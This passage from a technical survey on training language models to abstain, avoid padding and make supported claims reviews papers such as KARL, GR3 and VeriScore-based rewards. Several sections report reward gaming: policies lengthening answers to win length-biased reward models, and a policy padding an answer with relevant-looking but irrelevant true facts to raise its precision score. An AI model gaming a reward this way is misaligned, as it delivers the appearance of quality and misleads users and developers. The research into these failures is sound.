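Compared with the two-valued reward, the three-valued reward lowered the share of right answers by 7.8 points and the share of wrong answers by 28.9 points. Without retrieved documents, it produced about the same share of right answers as prompting (31.0% against 32.1%) and cut wrong answers from 53.1% to 20.5%. On a subset of CRAG questions that almost no method could answer, the policy abstained 84.5% of the time.

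Abstention also stayed selective outside the training domain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the policy abstained on 2.7% and got 84.6% right. R-Tuning, an older method, samples 256 answers to each training question, changes the question's label to "I don't know" if none is right, and trains the model to imitate these labels. The model trained this way abstained on 91.3% of the GSM8K problems and got 2.4% right, though it could solve 83% before this training.

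Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for an abstention. But they compared policies by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, which penalizes each wrong answer by 1. The following table also scores their CRAG results with a penalty of 3 per wrong answer.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
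| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

With the higher penalty, a reward of 0.5 does better, as the threshold formula predicts. No single value suits both a trivia game and a question about drug doses, so a developer who picks one is judging how much harm a wrong answer does.

### Sliding into constant abstention

The three-valued reward can also produce a policy that never answers. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained models with this reward on Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries. In the first training steps, abstentions rose quickly and right answers fell. In the worst case, with 64 questions in each training batch, the policy reached 100% abstention. Every reward in every group was then 0, so no answer scored above or below its group's average, and learning stopped.

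Gao and colleagues call this the abstention trap and trace it to the mix of groups early in training. A weak policy gets many questions wrong, so the most common kind of group with an abstention holds only abstentions and wrong answers. These groups all push the policy towards abstaining. Lowering the reward for abstaining doesn't weaken the push, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group with one abstention and one wrong answer, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the abstention earns 0 or −0.9. The push is correct for the questions in these groups, but the policy uses the same parameters for all questions, so it also starts abstaining on ones it could have learned to answer.

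KARL changes the reward for each question according to the group of answers sampled for it. If at least one is right, the question counts as answerable, and right answers earn 1 while wrong answers and abstentions both earn −1. If none is right, abstentions earn 1 and wrong answers −1. In the first of two training stages, half the questions use this adaptive reward and the other half use a plain reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Groups without a right answer provide no learning signal under the plain reward, which gives the policy time to improve its answers. The second stage uses the adaptive reward for all questions.

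Both parts of the first stage are necessary. With the adaptive reward alone from the start, Llama-3.1-8B answered 36.0% of NQ questions correctly, compared with 42.7% under the full method. With only the plain reward in the first stage, the policy stopped abstaining. The second stage couldn't restore abstention, because GRPO can reinforce only what the policy still produces.

| NQ | Right | Abstained | Wrong |
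|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompt only | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, prompt only | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, three-valued reward | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, KARL | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

KARL brings back wrong answers along with right ones. Gao and colleagues rank it first by a reliability score from earlier work that marks down heavy abstention. Under the simple scoring rule, the ranking depends on the penalty for each wrong answer. For Llama, KARL adds 7.8 points of right answers and 5.2 of wrong ones, so it scores higher if the penalty is below 1.5. For Qwen, it adds 14.4 points of right answers and 19.1 of wrong ones, so it scores higher only if the penalty is below about 0.75.

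KARL's adaptive reward explains the extra errors. If one answer in a group is right, even by luck, the question counts as answerable, and abstentions in that group earn the same reward as wrong answers, as they do under a two-valued reward. A policy with a 10% chance of being right would produce at least one right answer in 57% of groups of eight. KARL therefore encourages answers at confidence far below 50%, and this effect grows with group size.

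Constant abstention isn't always a training accident. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining on multiple-choice medical questions, with right answers worth 1 and wrong answers worth −1. Before training and with no option to abstain, Granite-3.3-2B got 46.8% of the questions right and Qwen-3-4B got 67.5%.

| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Granite-3.3-2B abstained | Qwen-3-4B abstained |
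|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

At a threshold of 25%, random guessing among four options breaks even, so abstaining offered neither model an advantage. Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% when the threshold passed its average accuracy of 46.8%. The scoring rule favours such a jump when a policy can barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The larger model's accuracy stayed above every threshold in the table, and its abstentions never jumped this way. The test sets held only about 100 questions, so the exact percentages are rough, but Granite's jump is too large to be noise.

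Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem on open-ended mathematics problems. Granite almost never said "I don't know" before training, so GRPO had no abstentions to reinforce, and the trained policy never abstained. Teaching the model to imitate some abstentions before GRPO solved this. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but right answers also fell, from 46% to 35%.

### Letting the user set the threshold

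A fixed reward trains the policy to use one confidence threshold for answering, but users asking about drug doses and users playing a trivia game need different thresholds. Behaviorally calibrated reinforcement learning aims to train one policy that serves both. The user sets a risk threshold t, and the policy should answer only when its chance of being right is at least t.

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tried stating t in the prompt, using Kalai and colleagues' proposed wording. They drew t at random between 0 and 1 for each training question and penalized wrong answers by t / (1 − t). The trained policy abstained about equally often whatever t the prompt stated, and it abstained too much even at t = 0, where it should always have answered.

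Wu and colleagues blame noisy training. The size of the penalties may also have contributed. A wrong answer loses 99 points at t = 0.99, and the average penalty over all thresholds is infinite, so a policy that hasn't yet learned to adjust its answers to the threshold does best by always abstaining.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) point out another obstacle in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* When every sampled answer in a group is an attempt, changing the threshold t doesn't affect the advantages. They used rewards of 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one, so raising t lowers both by the same amount, and subtracting the group's average cancels the change. The threshold affects the advantages only in groups that mix attempts with abstentions.

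Their experiment with Qwen3-14B is consistent with the failure that Wu and colleagues saw. When the stated threshold rose from 65% to 85%, the share of trivia questions that the policy answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points in a control whose reward ignored the stated threshold, so making the reward depend on the threshold did not noticeably make the policy more responsive to it. Training covered just 504 questions and results varied across three repeats, so it is unclear whether a larger run would succeed.

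Wu and colleagues then moved the threshold out of training. The policy answers every question and states a confidence q, and the system withholds the answer afterwards if q is below t. To find the matching reward, they rescaled the three values to 1 for a right answer, 2t − 1 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, which keeps the threshold at t, and averaged over all thresholds. The system shows the answer for every t up to q and withholds it for every t above q. The average reward is therefore

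- right answer: q + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = 2q − q²
- wrong answer: −q + ∫ from q to 1 of (2t − 1) dt = −q².

RLCR, the calibration method from MIT, uses these rewards. They make it best for the policy to state its true chance of being right, so a single policy trained this way can be used with any threshold.

Qwen3-4B, trained this way on mathematics, got 39.5% right on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, compared with 36.1% after ordinary training with a right-or-wrong reward. A right answer carried higher confidence than a wrong one 90% of the time, up from 79%. At a confidence threshold of 50%, the model showed a right answer or withheld a wrong one on 78.2% of problems. Always abstaining would have been right on 60.5%.

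The skill transferred less well to factual questions. Wu and colleagues report that the model's calibration on SimpleQA matched that of much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. But it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 0.46, so its confidence was typically around 50%. At a threshold of 50%, it made the better choice between answering and abstaining 54% of the time, while a system that never answered would have done so 94% of the time. However, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones somewhat better than before training (0.70 against 0.56, where 0.5 is guessing).

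Terven and colleagues got their best results without changing the answering model. They used 8,000 examples to train a separate selector, a lightly modified copy of the same model, to predict whether each answer was right. The system shows an answer only if the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, t. The score is 1 − t for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t for a wrong answer, and the table averages over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

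| Method | TriviaQA answered | Wrong among answers | TriviaQA score | NQ score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence, recalibrated | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | −0.031 |
| Best reinforcement learning variant | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | −0.023 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector answered more questions and got fewer of them wrong. On NQ, which it hadn't trained on, it still scored worse than if it had never answered. At the 85% threshold, 34% of the answers it gave were wrong, more than double the 15% error rate at which answering scores the same as abstaining.

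Terven and colleagues graded answers by exact match with a list of accepted answers. When they reviewed 150 responses by hand, with suggestions from ChatGPT, they found 40 correct answers that exact matching had rejected. After the corrections, their main finding on TriviaQA held, and the NQ results still did not show a benefit over silence. Using such strict grading in a training reward would teach a policy to abstain on questions it can answer.

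### What released models do

The evaluation company Artificial Analysis scores released models with a penalty of 1. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) launched with 6,000 hard questions in 42 subjects, from taxation to software libraries. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), drops questions that had become too easy. It reports three measures:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
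- The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions not answered correctly, a group that also includes partial answers and abstentions.
- The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, from −100 to 100.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. When the benchmark launched in November 2025, the best models scored barely above zero, and all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones. The lowest hallucination rate then was above 25%.

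Fable 5.2's hallucination rate can be estimated from its accuracy (79%) and net score (67). Wrong answers account for 79 − 67 = 12% of all questions, and wrong answers and abstentions together account for 100 − 79 = 21%. The rate is therefore 12 / 21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published figures means it could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. So when the model with the best net score doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer more than half the time instead of abstaining. Its net score is still high because it answers most questions correctly.

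The hallucination rate alone can make a model that knows very little look good. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, ranks third with a rate of 8%. The table compares Fable 5.2 with two invented models.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partial | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (wrong answers derived) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 67 |
| Invented small model | 5% | 7.6% | 87.4% | 8% | −2.6 |
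| Invented model that never answers | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

The invented small model is wrong more often than right when it answers, yet its hallucination rate is a seventh of Fable 5.2's.

The net score assumes that a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct answer does good. With a penalty of 9 instead of 1, Fable 5.2 would score about 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, and either Gemini model would need to get only 15% of the questions right to beat it. This assumes each model's answers stay the same, though a model told about the higher penalty might abstain more.

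Developers have begun to report similar measures. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model. The card reports a net score that also gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. They also note that OpenAI, in the published rules for its models, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but doesn't specify how far apart the three should be.

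Scores like these don't show which training reward produced a model's behaviour. A low hallucination rate could come from a three-valued reward, examples of "I don't know" in the training data, a selector that withholds doubtful answers, or the prompt. The prompt alone can have a large effect. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of the SimpleQA questions unanswered when it was told nothing about scoring, and 1.5% when it was told that abstaining would earn no credit.

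## Verbosity: length, detail and padding

Training on preferences usually pushes a policy toward longer answers and away from short ones like "I don't know." The added words may inform the reader or may only make the answer look thorough.

An answer's length is the number of words or tokens in it, and its detail is the number of supported claims it makes. Verbosity, or padding, is length that adds no relevant supported claims.

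| Answer | Text | Words | Supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and complete | "The Suez Canal opened in 1869. Ships sailing between Europe and Asia no longer had to go round Africa." | 19 | 2 |
| Long and informative | "The Suez Canal opened in November 1869, after ten years of digging. Ships sailing between Europe and Asia no longer had to go round Africa, which shortened the voyage from London to Bombay by thousands of kilometres. Steamships gained most, because the Red Sea's winds made the route difficult under sail." | 51 | 6 |
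| Long and padded | "What an interesting and very important question! The Suez Canal opened in 1869, so 1869 is the year in which the canal opened. As for the difference it made, it made a real difference: ships sailing between Europe and Asia no longer had to go round Africa, as they had before." | 51 | 2 |

The two long answers have the same number of words, so a rule based on length alone can't rank them. A sound reward ranks the padded answer last because it contains no information that the short one lacks. The order of the other two depends on the user. Someone checking a date wants the short answer, and someone writing an essay probably wants the informative one.

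More detail usually brings more errors. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), 94.5% of the claims in biographies of about 100 words were supported, compared with 90.5% in those of about 500 words. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, the longer biography has five times as many claims and nearly nine times as many unsupported ones.

### How much of RLHF's gain was length

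Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of preferences. WebGPT holds human votes on answers to general questions, Stack holds upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD holds synthetic preferences between chat replies. To find out how much of the rise in reward came from length, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared answers from before and after training within each bin. They then dropped the reward model altogether and trained on a formula that looks only at length,

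R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

which is highest when an answer hits a target length L.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain left at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Win rate, longest of eight answers from the starting model | 48% | 57% | 52% |

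Rewarding length alone worked about as well as using a reward model trained on preferences. On Stack, more of the gain remained at equal length, possibly because the answers there were already close to the length limit.

These win rates come from language models judging in place of humans, and the models may favor longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. On WebGPT, the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won slightly less than half the time, while the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the policy lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive. Without the penalty, its win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Some of the added length may therefore have been detail, but nobody counted the claims in the answers.

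On WebGPT, the reward model had mostly learned to score answers by their length. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, and it predicted 61.5% of human choices. After retraining on data balanced by length, it predicted 52.6%, barely better than chance.

Public leaderboards had the same fault. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with answers from a baseline model. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed that asking the baseline model itself to be concise or to give as much detail as possible moved its win rate from 22.9% to 64.3%. They corrected the score by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

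P(model wins) = σ(model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term).

The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length has less effect. Setting the length term to zero then estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. With this correction, the same two prompts moved the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The ranking of models also came closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes, with the rank correlation rising from 0.94 to 0.98. That improvement could be due to chance. The correction does not measure detail, so if the judge preferred a long answer for its six claims, the formula can attribute part of that preference to length and remove it.

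### Subtracting, separating and rescaling

The simplest correction during training subtracts a penalty for each token:

reward = r(x, y) − α · length.

The penalty lowers the scores of both long canal answers by the same amount, so it doesn't favour the informative one. It also penalises a policy for the six extra words in "I'm not sure, but I think", which can increase overconfidence. Singhal and colleagues tried a similar penalty, and training failed on two of their three datasets. On the third, answers got shorter but won only 44% of comparisons with ordinary PPO.

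Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, changed the reward model instead. ODIN has two output layers, or heads, reading the same activation. One gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum, and an added term,

|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length),

pushes the quality score's correlation with length toward zero and the length score's toward one. A further term keeps the two heads' weights at right angles. After this training, developers throw the length head away and train the policy on r_Q alone.

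On the OpenAssistant preferences, ODIN reduced the rank correlation between score and length from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When GPT-4 compared policies at similar lengths, those trained with ODIN beat those trained with an ordinary reward model. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward also helped, though less, and it was tested in fewer training runs.

Even with zero correlation between its scores and length, ODIN agreed with judges far less often when they had chosen the shorter answer (45.4% of the time) than when they had chosen the longer one (82.4%). The ordinary reward model agreed with them on shorter answers only 39.3% of the time. There is also a risk of undervaluing detail, because if longer answers in the data really do contain more of it, a score uncorrelated with length can't give them full credit for it.

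Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, object to subtraction for a different reason. A policy can raise a subtracted reward just by being brief, however bad the answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0, and each word costs 0.02. A wrong answer of 10 words then scores −0.2, the same as a right answer of 60 words. Their method, GR3 (group relative reward rescaling), multiplies instead:

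reward = R / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

A wrong answer that earns 0 earns 0 at any length. The average length comes from the answers that GRPO samples for the same prompt, so a question that needs a long answer gets a larger allowance. R has to be positive, because shrinking a negative score would reward length. Li and colleagues therefore subtract a reference answer's score from the raw score and pass the difference through σ.

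The strength α matters a great deal. Suppose the three canal answers form a group, and the reward model slightly prefers the informative one.

| Answer | Words | R | Reward with α = 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and complete | 19 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Long and informative | 51 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Long and padded | 51 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Group average | 40 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The penalty moves the informative answer from above the group's average to below it, so GRPO would now discourage it. Li and colleagues set the penalty strength to 0.33 for mathematics and programming but only 0.00133 for chat. The chat setting would leave the scores in this example unchanged to two decimal places. Such a weak penalty can still influence training, presumably because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, which may be tiny when every answer scores near the top.

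The chat experiments used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the reward models in the hedging audit, to train Qwen3 models. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult user prompts on which a judge model compares answers.

| Qwen3-8B | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | Length-controlled AlpacaEval | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GR3 | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

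Ordinary GRPO doubled the length of the answers, while GR3 kept it almost constant and ended with a slightly higher score. The Arena-Hard scores aren't corrected for length, but GR3's answers were no longer than the starting model's, so length can't explain its gain. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO raised the Arena-Hard score from 66.6 to 85.8 while the length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell from 40.1 to 33.9, which suggests that much of the apparent improvement came from length. GR3 improved both scores, to 85.9 and 44.1. Neither test measures how many claims are supported, so the gains could come partly from style.

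A newer comparison, *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable to GR3. It measured how often GR3 turns an above-average answer into a below-average one, or the reverse, as in the canal example. With α at 0.3, this happened to 11.7% of answers under graded scores and to 0.3% when the same scores were converted to pass or fail. Graded scores within a group often lie close together, so a modest length factor is enough to reverse their order.

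Their alternative, QGLAS, first computes each answer's advantage from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to answers that are above average in quality and shorter than the other above-average ones. In the canal group, the short answer would get a bonus and the other two would keep their advantages. The bonus can raise the short answer's advantage above the informative one's, but it shrinks when the good answers' quality scores differ widely, and it never makes a positive advantage negative.

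When responses were about 30% shorter than under unpenalized training, QGLAS kept 98% to 102% of the quality gain on two models, and GR3 kept 70% to 75%. When Weng and colleagues cancelled GR3's reversed updates and changed nothing else, it kept 87% on the smaller model instead of 75%, so the reversals account for part of the loss. The comparison isn't quite a retest of Li and colleagues' result, because α was more than 200 times their chat setting, the training algorithm did not divide by the group's spread, and the token counts included the model's reasoning. Some of the saving may therefore be in text that no user reads.

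### When reward models punish length

Developers of newer reward models have tried to remove the preference for length from the training data. Fein and colleagues tested such models on GSM8K's school mathematics problems. For each problem, they took a correct and an incorrect solution by the same model, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. They then had the model rewrite the correct solution at two to three times the length, averaging 477 words, while keeping its answer. A reward model that rewards correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often at either length.

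| Reward model | Picks the correct solution, original | Picks it, verbose | Verbose, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% shows only that it prefers long ones. The four newer models are biased toward short solutions. AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one 44% of the time. It is reasonable to lower a correct solution's score for padding, but not below the score of a wrong one. The text added in the rewrites was also not necessarily padding, since the prompt asked for more explanation of each step, which a pupil might want.

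The last column shows the effect of projecting out a length direction, the same operation as for hedges. The projection narrowed the gap for all five models. Accuracy on the original solutions stayed about the same, except for DeBERTa, where it fell by nearly four points.

A length bias measured on mathematics doesn't predict the bias in chat. Skywork-Llama-8B gave verbose mathematics solutions lower scores, yet GRPO training with it as the reward model doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. On the broader prompts of RewardBench 2, its scores rose with length (a rank correlation of 0.27), and the correction fitted on mathematics raised this correlation to 0.31. Fein and colleagues fitted a new direction to chat answers for a separate test on AlpacaEval prompts. Using the corrected scores to choose the best of 64 candidates improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward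 models.

### Whether length can signal doubt

Models also write more when they are uncertain. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and define it as giving a response that could be shorter without losing information, even though the prompt asked for concision. They describe five forms: vagueness, repeating the question, listing several candidates, needless detail and needless formatting. One model, asked for the size of a dataset, replied "It is very large" instead of 3,029. Another, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when the correct answer was bunny costumes.

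Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models on five question datasets with answers of one to three tokens, and counted any response of more than three tokens as verbose. GPT-4o was verbose 29% of the time on average. Verbose responses contained on average 12 percentage points less of the correct answer than concise ones, even though extra words cannot lower the score on this measure. Verbose responses scored higher in 7 of the 70 combinations of model and dataset. Uncertainty also rose with length in the four models examined for it. They suggest that when no informative word stands out as the likely first word, the model picks a safe opening, such as repeating the question, and then has to finish the sentence.

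They used the signal by passing a question to a stronger model whenever the weaker model's response was verbose. For the same cost, this gave better answers than choosing between the models at random. But the cut-off was three tokens, so even "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds", in reply to a question about who ran the fastest 40-yard dash, counts as verbose. The results therefore provide little evidence about paragraph-length answers.

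Most of the other evidence comes from reasoning models, whose written reasoning runs to thousands of tokens. In *U-Space* (2026), the median wrong trace was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark, but the two distributions overlapped heavily. Difficulty may explain part of the link, since hard questions take more reasoning and also produce more errors. It doesn't explain all of it, because *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) found that longer reasoning correlated with lower accuracy even among attempts at the same question.

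How the length of a reasoning trace relates to accuracy depends on the model and the task. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1 got 93% of mathematics problems right when its traces were of middling length, but only 44% in its longest tenth of traces. For QwQ and Qwen3, accuracy hardly changed with length, and their longest traces were mostly harmless rechecking. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports that on one set of mathematics problems, length separated right answers from wrong ones well in all eight models tested, with scores of 0.84 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing. On unfamiliar tasks these scores fell by 0.08 to 0.22, and length carried over less well than any other signal compared.

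A developer could therefore use length to decide which answers to check first, after setting the cut-off using the same model's answers to questions from the same kind of task whose correct answers are known. A length penalty would make length less useful for this, since a policy that has learned to keep every answer short may be just as unsure as before. Length is also a poor substitute for a hedge, because readers tend to take it as a reason for trust rather than doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiments, people trusted an answer more when its explanation was longer.

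## Factual support: precision, detail and relevance

Counting supported claims, unlike counting words, distinguishes the informative account of the Suez Canal from the padded one. Several groups have built training methods that break an answer into claims, check each claim against documents, and train the policy towards answers whose claims are supported. In their own tests, the share of wrong claims fell sharply. But when other researchers retrained models with five factuality methods in October 2026, they found almost no improvement over the untrained model.

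### True, supported and relevant

A claim may be true, supported by the documents a search returns, or helpful in answering the question, but none of these guarantees the others. Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened and a checker searches the web for evidence.

| Claim | True? | Supported by the pages found? | Addresses the question? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1869." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
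| "The Suez Canal opened on 17 November 1869." | Yes | No, if the pages give only the year | Yes |
| "The Suez Canal opened in 1859." | No | Yes, if a page confuses the opening with the start of digging | Yes |
| "The Panama Canal opened in 1914." | Yes | Yes | No |

Factual precision is the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, so it depends on the evidence as well as the answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, checked the same biographies twice, once against web search results and once against the subject's Wikipedia article. For models that wrote at length, precision was about 20 points lower with Wikipedia, which supported only two fifths of the claims that the web pages had supported. A true claim with no evidence gets the same label as a false one, so training on these labels rewards a policy for sticking to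 facts that are easy to look up.

### How a checker scores an answer

Most checkers follow the same steps:

1. A language model rewrites the answer as a list of claims that make sense on their own. "It opened in 1869" becomes "The Suez Canal opened in 1869."
2. A search engine looks for documents about each claim.
3. A language model reads the documents and labels the claim supported or unsupported.

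If an answer makes T claims and S of them are supported, its precision is S/T. Many papers combine precision with a measure of detail called recall, min(1, S/K), where K is the number of supported claims expected of a full answer, often the median count among the models compared. The harmonic mean of precision and recall is F1@K. With K = 20, an answer with six claims, all supported, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.3 and an F1@20 of 0.46.

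FActScore (2023) introduced this procedure for biographies, and VeriScore (2024) extended it to other topics by extracting only verifiable claims. SAFE, released between the two, also discarded irrelevant claims, but VeriScore criticizes this step for removing many verifiable ones. VeriScore therefore credits the Panama Canal claim in the table, and any supported claim raises its recall. *Beyond Precision* (2026) measures recall more strictly, by listing the relevant facts in documents retrieved for the question and counting how many the answer covers.

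The checkers make mistakes at every step. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, the two lists of extracted claims were identical less than half the time. VeriScore also counted bare song titles as supported claims, and it credited one woman's biography twice for the claim that she was a community leader. Two of the researchers labeled 300 claims by hand, using the same kind of evidence. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of VeriScore's "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones, so its precision scores are probably too low.

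Slowness was another obstacle to using these scores as rewards. The original VeriScore took about two minutes per answer, and a training run needs many thousands of scores. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta (2026) cut the time per answer to under five seconds by extracting, searching and judging in parallel.

### Preference pairs ranked by support

Earlier methods avoided the problem by scoring answers before training began. FactTune samples several answers to each prompt, scores them with FActScore, and uses DPO to train the model to prefer the better-supported answer in each pair.

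FLAME first sorts prompts by whether they call for facts. For prompts that do, it fine-tunes the model on its own answers, because training a model to imitate facts it never learned can teach it to invent things. It then applies DPO to pairs of answers ranked by precision. For other prompts, it ranks answers by how well they follow instructions. Llama 2 70B's published FActScore on biographies was 47.9 with FLAME and 42.3 with standard training. Most of that difference was present after fine-tuning, when the scores were 49.5 and 44.7, and DPO then lowered both.

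Pairs prepared in advance go out of date as the policy changes. Training on them also tends to shorten answers, since the better-supported answer often leaves more out. To prevent this, Chen and colleagues at Meta paired only answers whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. DPO on these pairs raised the precision of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 45.0% to 67.8% without reducing the number of supported claims. But GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers better than the original's only 37.8% of the time, so matching lengths was not enough to keep the answers useful.

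However, a judge of overall quality can't replace the checker. The reasoning model QwQ won 68% of comparisons with its non-reasoning counterpart, Qwen 2.5, although only 38.3% of QwQ's claims were supported, compared with 51.4% of Qwen 2.5's. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on such a judge's scores, and the share of wrong claims in its long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%.

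### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

The Meta researchers combined the checker with a judge. Their reward is

R = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · w.

Here F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. w is 1 if a language model rates the answer above a reference answer from the starting model, and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are the weights on detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

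Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero, but Amatya and colleagues point out that it also favours longer answers. A perfect answer scores 0.5 on the precision term if it makes one claim and 0.98 if it makes fifty.

Suppose a user asks for an account of the Suez Canal and gets one of three answers. The first gives only the year the canal opened, 1869. The second contains fifty claims, five of them unsupported, and is the only one of the three that is better than the reference answer. The third contains fifty supported claims about the Panama Canal.

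| Weights | Short (F = 1, T = 1) | Full (F = 45, T = 50) | Stray (F = 50, T = 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision only | 0.500 | 0.882 | 0.980 |
| μ = 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 0.507 | 1.021 | 1.020 |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 0.569 | 1.365 | 1.374 |

When the reward counts only precision, the stray answer scores much higher than the full one. Adding a relevance weight of 0.1 puts the full answer ahead by 0.002, and adding a detail weight of 0.1 reverses the order again. Meta's version of GRPO doesn't divide by the spread of rewards in the group, so a lead of 0.002 would have almost no effect on training.

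Suppose the evidence will support an extra claim with probability p. Adding the claim raises the precision term on average if (F + p) / (T + 2) > F / (T + 1), which simplifies to p > F / (T + 1). For the full answer, p must exceed 88%. A detail weight of 0.1 lowers this threshold to about 79%, so it encourages riskier claims. But a truism about canals in general has a p of nearly 1, so it passes either threshold and is safer to add than another fact about Suez.

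Early in their experiments, Chen and colleagues saw a policy pad an answer with facts that were correct but irrelevant. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details, and then listed many facts about immigration law.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different weights and averaged the results over six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged how often the trained models' answers beat the original model's.

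| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
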